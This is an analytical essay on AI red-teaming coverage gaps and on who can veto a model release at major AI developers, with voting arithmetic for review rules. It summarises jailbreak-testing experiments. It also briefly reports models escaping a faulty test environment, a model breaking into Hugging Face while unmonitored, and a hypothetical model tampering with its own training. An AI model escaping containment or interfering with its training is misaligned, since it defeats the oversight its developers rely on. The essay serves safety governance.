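An earlier review, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), similarly found that crowds with limited time focused on risks that were easy to trigger, and warned that harder ones "may remain completely untested." But its evidence for this came from Anthropic's exercise and DEF CON, so it isn't independent support for what those exercises show.

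This pattern doesn't establish social shirking. Participants in a public competition usually have no assigned area, so someone who ignores legal misinformation hasn't failed to do a job. They may have found another challenge easier or more fun, or they may have assumed that someone else in such a large crowd would try it, which would be diffusion of responsibility.

Organisers could distinguish these explanations by showing a random half of participants how many people had already tried each challenge. People who had assumed that others were covering legal misinformation should move to it when they see that hardly anyone has tried it. People who avoided it because it was difficult should mostly stay where they are. The organisers would need to offer both groups the same points and avoid suggesting that a neglected challenge gives a better chance of winning.

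### How instructions change what testers find

Paid testers usually receive instructions, which can also create gaps. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 past exercises and methods, of which 38 relied on people and 190 on automation. They found that instructions varied along thirteen dimensions, including length, how narrowly they named a risk, and whether they defined harm. Some instructions only told testers to make the model behave badly, while others set out detailed categories of harm.

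The researchers then tested some of these differences with AI agents as the attackers. They took five sets of instructions from real exercises with human testers and had a model rewrite each for three kinds of harm, at three levels of detail. The least detailed instructions named a broad kind of harm, such as physical harm, the next named a type within it, and the most detailed added one specific example.

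This produced 45 sets of instructions. The same attacking model wrote 100 attacks for each set, and the researchers used each attack on five target models, for 22,500 attempts in total. Another model judged the responses. Removing failed responses left 20,812 results.

| What varied | Share of attacks that succeeded |
| --- | --- |
| Level of detail about the harm | Low 18.3%, medium 16.1%, high 17.3% |
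| Length of instructions | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| Examples | With 21.7%, without 14.4% |
| Definition of harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% |

The effect of detail varied by type of harm, which the averages don't show. More detail lowered the success rate for physical harm and harm to people's autonomy. For psychological harm, the rate fell from 20.7% to 16.0% at the middle level of detail, then rose to 22.7% at the highest. Feffer and colleagues suggest that a well-defended model refuses when a request names a severe physical harm, but that a vague request can get past its refusals. So no single level of detail works best for every vendor's instructions.

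The results for length, examples and definitions are weaker evidence because the researchers did not vary these features experimentally. The features came mostly from the five original instructions. Judging by the averages, only two of the five had examples and only two had definitions. The originals also differed in other ways, such as tone and suggested tactics, which could have caused the differences in success. The researchers used a statistical model to try to account for differences between the originals, but with only five of them, even thousands of attacks can't settle whether length, examples or definitions affected success.

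The choice of harm mattered nearly as much as the choice of target model. A typical change of harm multiplied the odds of success by about 1.24, and a typical change of target by about 1.31. These would raise a 17% success rate to about 20% and 21%, respectively. The shifts are small, but a company comparing two red-team reports could conclude that one model is safer when the red teams had just been given different instructions.

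These experiments involved no human testers. The researchers repeated them with a more capable model and found the same main patterns, but people may respond differently to an example or a definition. A higher success rate also doesn't mean better coverage. An agent given an example might imitate it and produce many successful attacks that all reveal the same weakness.

If human testers respond at all similarly, sending every vendor identical instructions would tend to leave the same gaps in their testing. A company could give one vendor examples of a harm and another only its name, then compare the kinds of flaws they find.

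### Gaps between vendors

A company that hires several vendors can assign areas more deliberately, but it can still leave out areas that no contract covers. Suppose one vendor tests for privacy leaks in English and another tests for offensive language in Khmer. Neither contract covers whether the model reveals medical records when someone asks in Khmer. Both vendors may have done everything they agreed to, and each could reasonably assume the other had tested for this. We don't know how often vendors make that assumption, because nobody running these exercises asked them.

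Vendors' contracts can also leave combinations of software untested. Red-teaming usually examines a model in isolation, according to CSET (2025), a Georgetown University research centre that held a workshop on AI testing in December 2024. An app might connect a model to a search engine and other services, so a vendor that tests only the model can't find failures caused by those connections.

A vendor's findings about one company's model may also never reach another company that could use them. After the second competition, Gray Swan gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones, but gave the full set only to the British and American government testing institutes. In repeat tests, attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. Anthropic's competitors therefore didn't receive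 some of the attacks most likely to work on their own models, at least through this arrangement. There are good reasons not to circulate working attacks widely, but the government institutes could warn a developer when a competitor's problem probably affects its model too.

Companies that use the same vendor can compare their models on the same tests, but they also share the vendor's mistakes. Both competitions tested several companies' models with Gray Swan's scenarios and automated judging. If a shared automated judge doesn't detect a kind of harm, every company's report will omit it.

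The British and American institutes commented on the second competition's scenarios and scoring, Anthropic suggested improvements to its design, and Meta helped develop scenarios. Their input probably caught some mistakes. But unless someone was responsible for checking the details, each organisation could have assumed that another had done it.

The same applies to a vendor's test environment. A vendor that reused a faulty environment for several clients could let each client's models escape, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026. Before a test begins, the client should therefore know who checked that the model can't reach real systems, and have someone on its own staff confirm this.

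### Giving each area a named tester

The simplest remedy is a table that lists each combination of harm, language and use, and who will test it. The company fills it in before testing starts, so it can still address the gaps. In the invented example below, the last column gives the chance of finding a one-in-1,000 flaw.

| Harm | Language | Use | Tester | Attempts | Chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
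| Privacy leak | English | Office agent | Vendor A | 3,000 | 95% |
| Privacy leak | Khmer | Office agent | Vendor B | 500 | 39% |
| False legal advice | English | Chat | Internal team | 400 | 33% |
| False legal advice | Khmer | Chat | Nobody | 0 | 0% |

The entry "Nobody" keeps the launch approver from assuming that a vendor has covered that combination. A named tester, like the biologist who alone covers biology, should also be less tempted to leave the work to others. The most dangerous combinations still need a second tester.

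No company can test every combination. Ten harms, ten languages and five uses make 500 combinations, so 10,000 attempts would allow only 20 for each, which gives a 2% chance of finding the flaw. The company has to choose, giving more attempts to severe harms and to areas where earlier models failed. It can also start with a few attempts in many areas to look for easy failures like the one in Khmer, then concentrate on those that look weak.

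Assigned quotas can stop testers from drifting towards the easiest areas. STAR (2024), a red-teaming method from Google DeepMind, gives testers instructions that specify what to target. Gray Swan's second competition used a milder form of steering to spread attention across models. It hid the models' names and listed them in a different random order for each participant, with the first model selected by default. Most models attracted between 130 and 160 people. Participants could still choose their scenarios freely, so some scenarios may have received much less attention than others.

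Testers can fill a quota of attempts with trivial variations on one attack, as crowdworkers can when they are paid by the conversation. It would be better to require a minimum number of hours and different approaches, and to have someone read a sample of the work. Planted flaws could also show whether testers who meet their quota are finding anything.

A company should also leave some time unassigned. When reviewers sorted Anthropic's attacks into 20 categories, "Other" was common, so a list written in advance would probably have missed something. Ganguli and colleagues suggest combining a list of known harms with open exploration. Prizes can encourage that exploration. CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge* describes a later DEF CON challenge that asked people to find flaws missing from the model's documentation. A company could similarly pay a bonus for a serious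 flaw in an unassigned area.

After testing, the company should publish a list of what nobody tested. Dziemian and colleagues do much of this for their competition. They report that they tested most models with extended reasoning switched off, asked vendors to turn off extra safety filters, and didn't study attacks spread over several turns. Three of the models couldn't process images, so participants attacked them in only 29 of the 37 scenarios. These details make it harder to mistake the competition for a test of everything an agent might do.

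Feffer and colleagues also recommend publishing the instructions, or at least describing them along the thirteen dimensions if the exact words could help someone misuse a model. Publishing a list of gaps carries a similar risk, because it shows attackers what nobody has tested. For the most dangerous areas, a company could publish only a general description and give the full list to the launch approver and a government testing body. The approver needs to see the list before deciding on the release, while there is still time to have the missing areas tested.

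## Who can stop a release

Finding a flaw prevents harm only if someone then delays or changes the release. The launch approver can always do this by withholding approval. A separate veto matters when the launch approver wants to go ahead but someone else thinks the model isn't safe. AI developers describe in detail who writes and reads their safety reports, but they are much less clear about who has the final say in that disagreement.

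### What the developers' own rules say

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can't stop a release. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, leadership can make decisions without the group's participation, and the group has no ability to "filibuster", so leadership can launch a model before the group finishes its review. Leadership also chooses the group's chair, who makes any final decision the group needs, so a divided group could send the same recommendation as a unanimous one. OpenAI also asks the group to keep its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible. The group does have the final say on whether the framework covers a model when this is unclear.

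OpenAI's board can overrule leadership. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware included the role of the board's Safety and Security Committee in their terms for the restructuring. The Associated Press reported that this four-person committee, led by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, could halt a release it found unsafe. Kolter described a milder power to request delays until OpenAI had met certain conditions, and wouldn't say whether the committee had ever used it. The committee still has the clearest veto at OpenAI, but it reviews releases last, when people depend most on earlier reviewers' conclusions.

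In the newer Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable unless further safeguards reduce that risk enough. The framework refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for who decides, and that document leaves the judgement to leadership, so the promise doesn't appear to be an automatic veto. For EU purposes, the board of OpenAI Ireland, a subsidiary, oversees these risks, but OpenAI doesn't say that the board can block a launch.

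Under the version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that applied until February 2026, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided together whether to proceed with a release. They had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, before going ahead. The trust advises leadership on major decisions about AI risk and can appoint a majority of the board, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. Its main power is over the board, which supervises the chief executive. That power could correct a pattern of bad decisions, but it is a slow way to stop an imminent launch.

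A third version of the policy took effect in February 2026. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* lists objections by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, including that the new version abandons Anthropic's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it can't give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied with examples of costly decisions the company had made, such as delaying its Mythos model. The delay is evidence that Anthropic's leaders will sometimes hold back a model, but Calvin objects that the policy no longer obliges them to. Without such a rule, a worried reviewer has to persuade them each time.

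Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, when a model reaches an alert threshold, one or more of three company councils must approve the plan for dealing with the risk. The framework doesn't specify which, so each council could expect another to take the hard cases. Meta's Frontier AI Framework, also from February 2025, bars the release of a model that reaches its High threshold until Meta has reduced the risk. It leaves the judgement to unnamed senior decision-makers. Later versions of either policy may differ.

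| Developer and policy | Who advises | Who decides | Who can override | Who must be told |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a designee | Board, including its safety committee | Board committee, which can demand reports |
| Anthropic, until February 2026 | Staff and outside experts | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | – | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust |
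| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | – | One or more of three councils | – | Governments, for some serious risks |
| Meta, February 2025 | Internal and outside experts | Senior decision-makers | – | – |

(A dash means that the policy doesn't clearly give anyone the role. A company's board can normally overrule its executives even if the safety policy doesn't mention it.)

### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

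OpenAI's rules may soon change. On 18 August 2026, the company said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. No new version seems to have appeared by mid-November. The newest posts on OpenAI's *Safety* page on 10 November didn't include one, and on 16 November Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* still described the same mix of automated tests and deeper assessments.

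In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its Preparedness Framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, and that it would halt development of such a model until it had specified the safeguards the model would need. On 1 September 2026 it announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity, and set out the required safeguards in the same post. It announced the model's release two days later, which gave outsiders two days to question those safeguards. This may comply with the rule as written, but a company that decides at the last moment what counts as safe enough can set the standard to fit the model.

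The power to veto a release doesn't help if nobody thinks the model needs checking. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI now requires monitoring during reinforcement learning for every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. A fixed requirement like this is useful because no one has to suspect a particular model first.

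The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. OpenAI denied this, saying that it has research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement, who all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety (ETV Bharat, *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, notes that nobody disputes this division by subject, and concludes that no single team now has a complete view of the risks.

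Whichever account is right, the change didn't alter who can stop a release, because the Preparedness Framework had never given the team that power. But it may have changed what the people with that power hear. A leader who is solely responsible for cybersecurity has little reason to leave it to a colleague. Noticing a danger that spans two subjects, such as a model using its hacking skills to interfere with its own training, could now depend on Jain. Putting one member in charge of overall safety worked well in teams of AI agents, but that member could change anyone's work. Under OpenAI's published rules, the head of safety helps oversee the process but doesn't decide on launches.

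### Four ways to divide the decision

A company could give the decision to one accountable owner, let every review layer veto a release, take a majority vote, or treat all reviews as advice. Suppose three reviewers each catch 70% of seriously flawed models and wrongly object to 10% of sound ones, and that they make mistakes independently. If each has a veto, a flawed model gets through only when all three miss the flaw, so they stop

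1 − 0.3³ = 97%

of flawed models. They also wrongly stop 1 − 0.9³ = 27% of sound ones. A majority stops a flawed model if two or three reviewers catch it:

3 × 0.7² × 0.3 + 0.7³ = 78%

The same calculation with 10% in place of 70% gives 3% of sound models wrongly stopped.

| Rule | Flawed models stopped | Sound models wrongly stopped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One owner, reviewing alone | 70% | 10% |
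| A veto for each of three reviewers | 97% | 27% |
| Majority of three | 78% | 3% |
| Advice, followed half the time | 49% | 14% |
| All three must object | 34% | 0.1% |

The fourth row assumes that a launch approver stops half of the models to which at least one reviewer objects. The approver could instead ignore every objection, or act on every one, which would in effect give each reviewer a veto. The catch rate of advisory review therefore depends on which objections the approver acts on. To estimate it for OpenAI, we would need to know how often its leadership has rejected the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, and for what kinds of model.

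One accountable owner could also hear from all three reviewers before deciding. This differs from advice, though it looks the same on paper, because the owner answers for a release that goes wrong and can't blame a committee. Whether this makes the owner more careful depends on the consequences they face for approving a disastrous launch.

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), Sah and Stiglitz compared two rules for choosing projects when several people are involved. In a hierarchy, as they call it, a project needs approval at every level. In a polyarchy, a project that one decision-maker rejects can still go ahead if another accepts it. With equally skilled decision-makers, a hierarchy accepts fewer bad projects but also fewer good ones. Which rule does better depends on how many of the proposed projects are good, and on how bad it is to accept a bad project compared with rejecting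 a good one.

If 10 of every 100 AI models are seriously flawed, switching from a majority vote to individual vetoes stops about 1.9 more flawed models and wrongly stops about 22 more sound ones. The switch is worthwhile if releasing a flawed model does more than about 12 times as much harm as wrongly stopping a sound one. This ratio of harms is surely far higher for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, and lower for one that is a little too chatty. A company could therefore give every review layer a veto over catastrophic risks and decide on milder problems by vote.

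A mistaken objection also does less harm if it first leads to a quick recheck. Suppose a separate tester confirms 90% of justified objections and 20% of mistaken ones. Letting any one of three reviewers veto a release, subject to the recheck, would then stop 88% of flawed models and only 5% of sound ones. Requiring a majority to object, without a recheck, would stop fewer of both. The recheck works only if the launch waits for it and the tester is free to confirm unpopular objections.

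Vetoes stop fewer flawed models than these figures suggest if the reviewers tend to miss the same flaws. At the "high" level of dependence in the nuclear engineers' handbook, three veto holders would stop 87% of flawed models instead of 97%.

### How a veto changes effort

Those calculations hold each reviewer's catch rate fixed, but the rule could change how hard reviewers work. A veto could make a reviewer more careful, since nobody can later claim that the reviewer lacked the power to stop the release. It also addresses some red-teamers' complaint that their findings change nothing.

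When every reviewer has a veto, each reviewer's work is less likely to change the outcome. If three reviewers each have an independent 30% chance of missing a flaw, a veto holder's finding changes the outcome only when both of the others miss the flaw, which happens 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time. Under a majority vote, a reviewer's finding changes the outcome when exactly one of the other two catches the flaw, which happens 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time. A sole owner's finding always changes the outcome. A reviewer who thinks only about changing the outcome therefore has the most reason to shirk when everyone has a veto.

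Reviewers have more reason to relax when any one of them can veto a release than when a majority decides, but vetoes still work much better if they do relax. If each of three reviewers catches only 55% of flawed models, vetoes stop 91% of those models, while a majority vote stops 57%. Three veto holders who each catch only 33% do about as well together as one careful reviewer who catches 70%. With a majority vote, the group does worse than that reviewer once each member's catch rate drops below about 64%. A small decline in effort therefore does more harm under majority voting.

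We don't know how large these effects would be in practice, because none of the experiments on shared checking compared vetoes with votes. Experimenters could measure them by planting flaws in models and having reviewers examine the same models under different rules. They would score each reviewer's report separately, so that the way a rule combines reports couldn't affect the comparison.

Vetoes can also discourage people from speaking up. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, showed why a juror might vote to convict despite private doubts when conviction requires unanimity. The juror's vote matters only if everyone else has voted guilty, and their agreement is evidence of guilt. A reviewer with a veto could similarly reason that an objection would be decisive only if the other reviewers had found nothing, and that they are probably right.

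If 20% of models are flawed, the error rates above imply a 64% chance of a flaw when a reviewer feels that something is wrong. The chance falls to 16% if that reviewer assumes that the other two have cleared the model. Three reviewers who all reason this way could each notice the same flaw and stay silent. This matters most for judgement calls, such as the feeling that a model is slightly off, because a working attack is convincing whatever the other reviewers found.

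Reviewers can avoid the trap by reporting their evidence separately before anyone decides whether to object. Rechecks also help, because a reviewer can ask for two more days of testing without being sure that a model is dangerous.

### What outside bodies can do

Most of the outside checks added in 2025 and 2026 produce information that a company can act on or ignore. In November 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* described third-party assessments as a way to confirm the company's safety claims or provide more evidence for them. The embedded evaluators announced a year later get much deeper access, but ITPro's description of their tasks doesn't mention any power to delay a launch.

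In September 2026, Amodei proposed embedded evaluators with employee-like access, and Anthropic committed to having them whether or not other companies did. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says the evaluators have since begun work. Amodei also proposes that the law require them, along with risk assessments, testing and auditing, and limits on how fast companies may develop AI. An evaluator who works alongside staff might spot a problem early enough for the company to fix it. But if the company disagrees, the evaluator can usually only publish a report, perhaps after the launch.

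The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is also voluntary. President Trump signed it with the heads of six technology companies on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. OpenAI has said its embedded assessments support its commitments under the accord. A board committee could stop a release if the company gave it that power, but nobody can take a company to court for breaking the accord.

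The British government has also chosen to advise developers. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute isn't seeking to impose requirements, but hopes its recommended practices could later inform technical standards. The institute's tests can still influence a launch, and may have done so when it found attacks on GPT-5.5's safeguards, but the developer decides whether to release the model.

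European law is stronger. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a dangerous model. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice also promise to proceed with a model only if they judge its most serious risks acceptable. They send their report to the EU's AI Office but don't need its approval to launch. In practice, the Commission's power is mostly to take a model off the market, which can't undo the release of instructions for a weapon.

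California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state's attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation. The act does not require state approval for a launch, and that fine is small for a company with billions in revenue. The act may affect launches mainly by giving employees a much stronger objection to skipping a promised check, since doing so would now break the law and not just company policy.

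Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, explained that the company's draft federal bill would let the Commerce Department, backed by an independent evaluator's assessment, ask a court to block a model with dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards. thezvi quotes the explanation in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and considers the bill too weak to justify overriding state laws. Calvin has complained that the bill sets an enormously high bar for blocking a model.

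The voting figures illustrate Calvin's concern. If the department, the evaluator and the court must all agree to block a model, and each would independently favour blocking 70% of flawed ones, they would block 34% of them (the bottom row of the table of rules). The real figure could be much higher, because the department and the court would both see the evaluator's evidence and would probably agree more often. Requiring all three to agree also protects companies from a government that wants to block a model for political reasons, which is a good reason not to let one official decide.

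| Outside check | Is it binding? | Can it block a release? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Embedded evaluators at OpenAI and Anthropic | Voluntary | No, they report |
| White House accord | Voluntary | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | Voluntary | No, it tests and advises |
| EU AI Act | Law | Yes, mainly by restricting or withdrawing a model |
| California's transparency act | Law | No, but the state can seek fines |
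| Anthropic's draft federal bill | Proposal | Yes, through a court |

A company could give outside evaluators more influence without giving them a full veto. If they raise a serious objection, it could promise to delay the launch for, say, five working days and to publish its response before going ahead.

### What a veto owner needs

Whoever can veto a release needs enough independence to refuse, and enough scrutiny that neither approval nor refusal is an easy default. Written reasons help provide that scrutiny. OpenAI already promises to document the Safety Advisory Group's reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of its recommendation and the test results, subject to limits for highly sensitive information. Whoever approves the launch should also have to explain any departure from the group's advice, so that readers can learn why leadership disagreed.

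People who write their reasons after a decision tend to collect the arguments that support it, which is another reason for members of the review group to write down their views before they meet. They could also list the evidence they checked themselves. This would reveal shirking, such as when five people approve a model because of one report that only one of them has read.

Recording dissent preserves information that a single recommendation loses. An approver who sees that the group's only biologist objected on biological grounds should take that more seriously than a three-to-two vote on something nobody in the group knows much about. People who fear a future lawsuit may object to everything to protect themselves. A veto owner can discourage this by asking each objector what test result would change their mind, which someone who has examined the model can usually answer.

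Protection from launch incentives is harder to arrange. OpenAI's leadership decides each year whether to reappoint the members of the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the leadership's launches. Employees with shares may also gain from a successful launch. Those gains could be very large, since ETV Bharat reports that OpenAI is preparing for a stock-market listing that could value it at up to $1 trillion. Someone with veto power could instead serve a single fixed term, earn a salary unconnected to launch dates, and be dismissed early only with board approval. A person with no stake in the company might block too many releases, but a recheck and published reasons would expose repeated mistakes.

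OpenAI's rules also let it lower its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar ones. OpenAI must first conclude that this won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also say publicly that it is lowering its safeguards, and keep them stronger than the other developer's. Someone other than the launch approver should judge whether these conditions are met, because the argument that a rival has already released such a model will be most tempting when a launch is running late.

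The company also needs a rule for reviews that aren't finished by the deadline. Suppose a reviewer with veto power objects to 70% of the flawed models and 10% of the sound ones they finish reviewing, but misses the deadline for one in five of each kind. If unfinished reviews count as approval, the company blocks 56% of flawed models and 8% of sound ones. If they count as refusal, it blocks 76% and 28%.

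Counting silence as approval harms safety and discourages effort, since a reviewer who does nothing gets the same result as one who works hard and finds nothing. It also rewards a launch team for delivering the model late. Counting silence as refusal removes that reward, but lets a veto owner block a release without giving a reason. A sensible compromise is an automatic extension of fixed length, during which the model can't be released and the veto owner must list the remaining tests. If the owner still hasn't decided when the extension ends, the decision goes to a named deputy or the board committee, and the model stays unreleased until one of them signs.

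OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a danger threshold when it couldn't rule that out. Its rule against filibustering is less cautious, since it lets leadership go ahead while the Safety Advisory Group is still undecided. OpenAI has good reason to stop an advisory group from blocking a launch by never finishing its work, but limiting how long the group can delay a launch would also prevent that.
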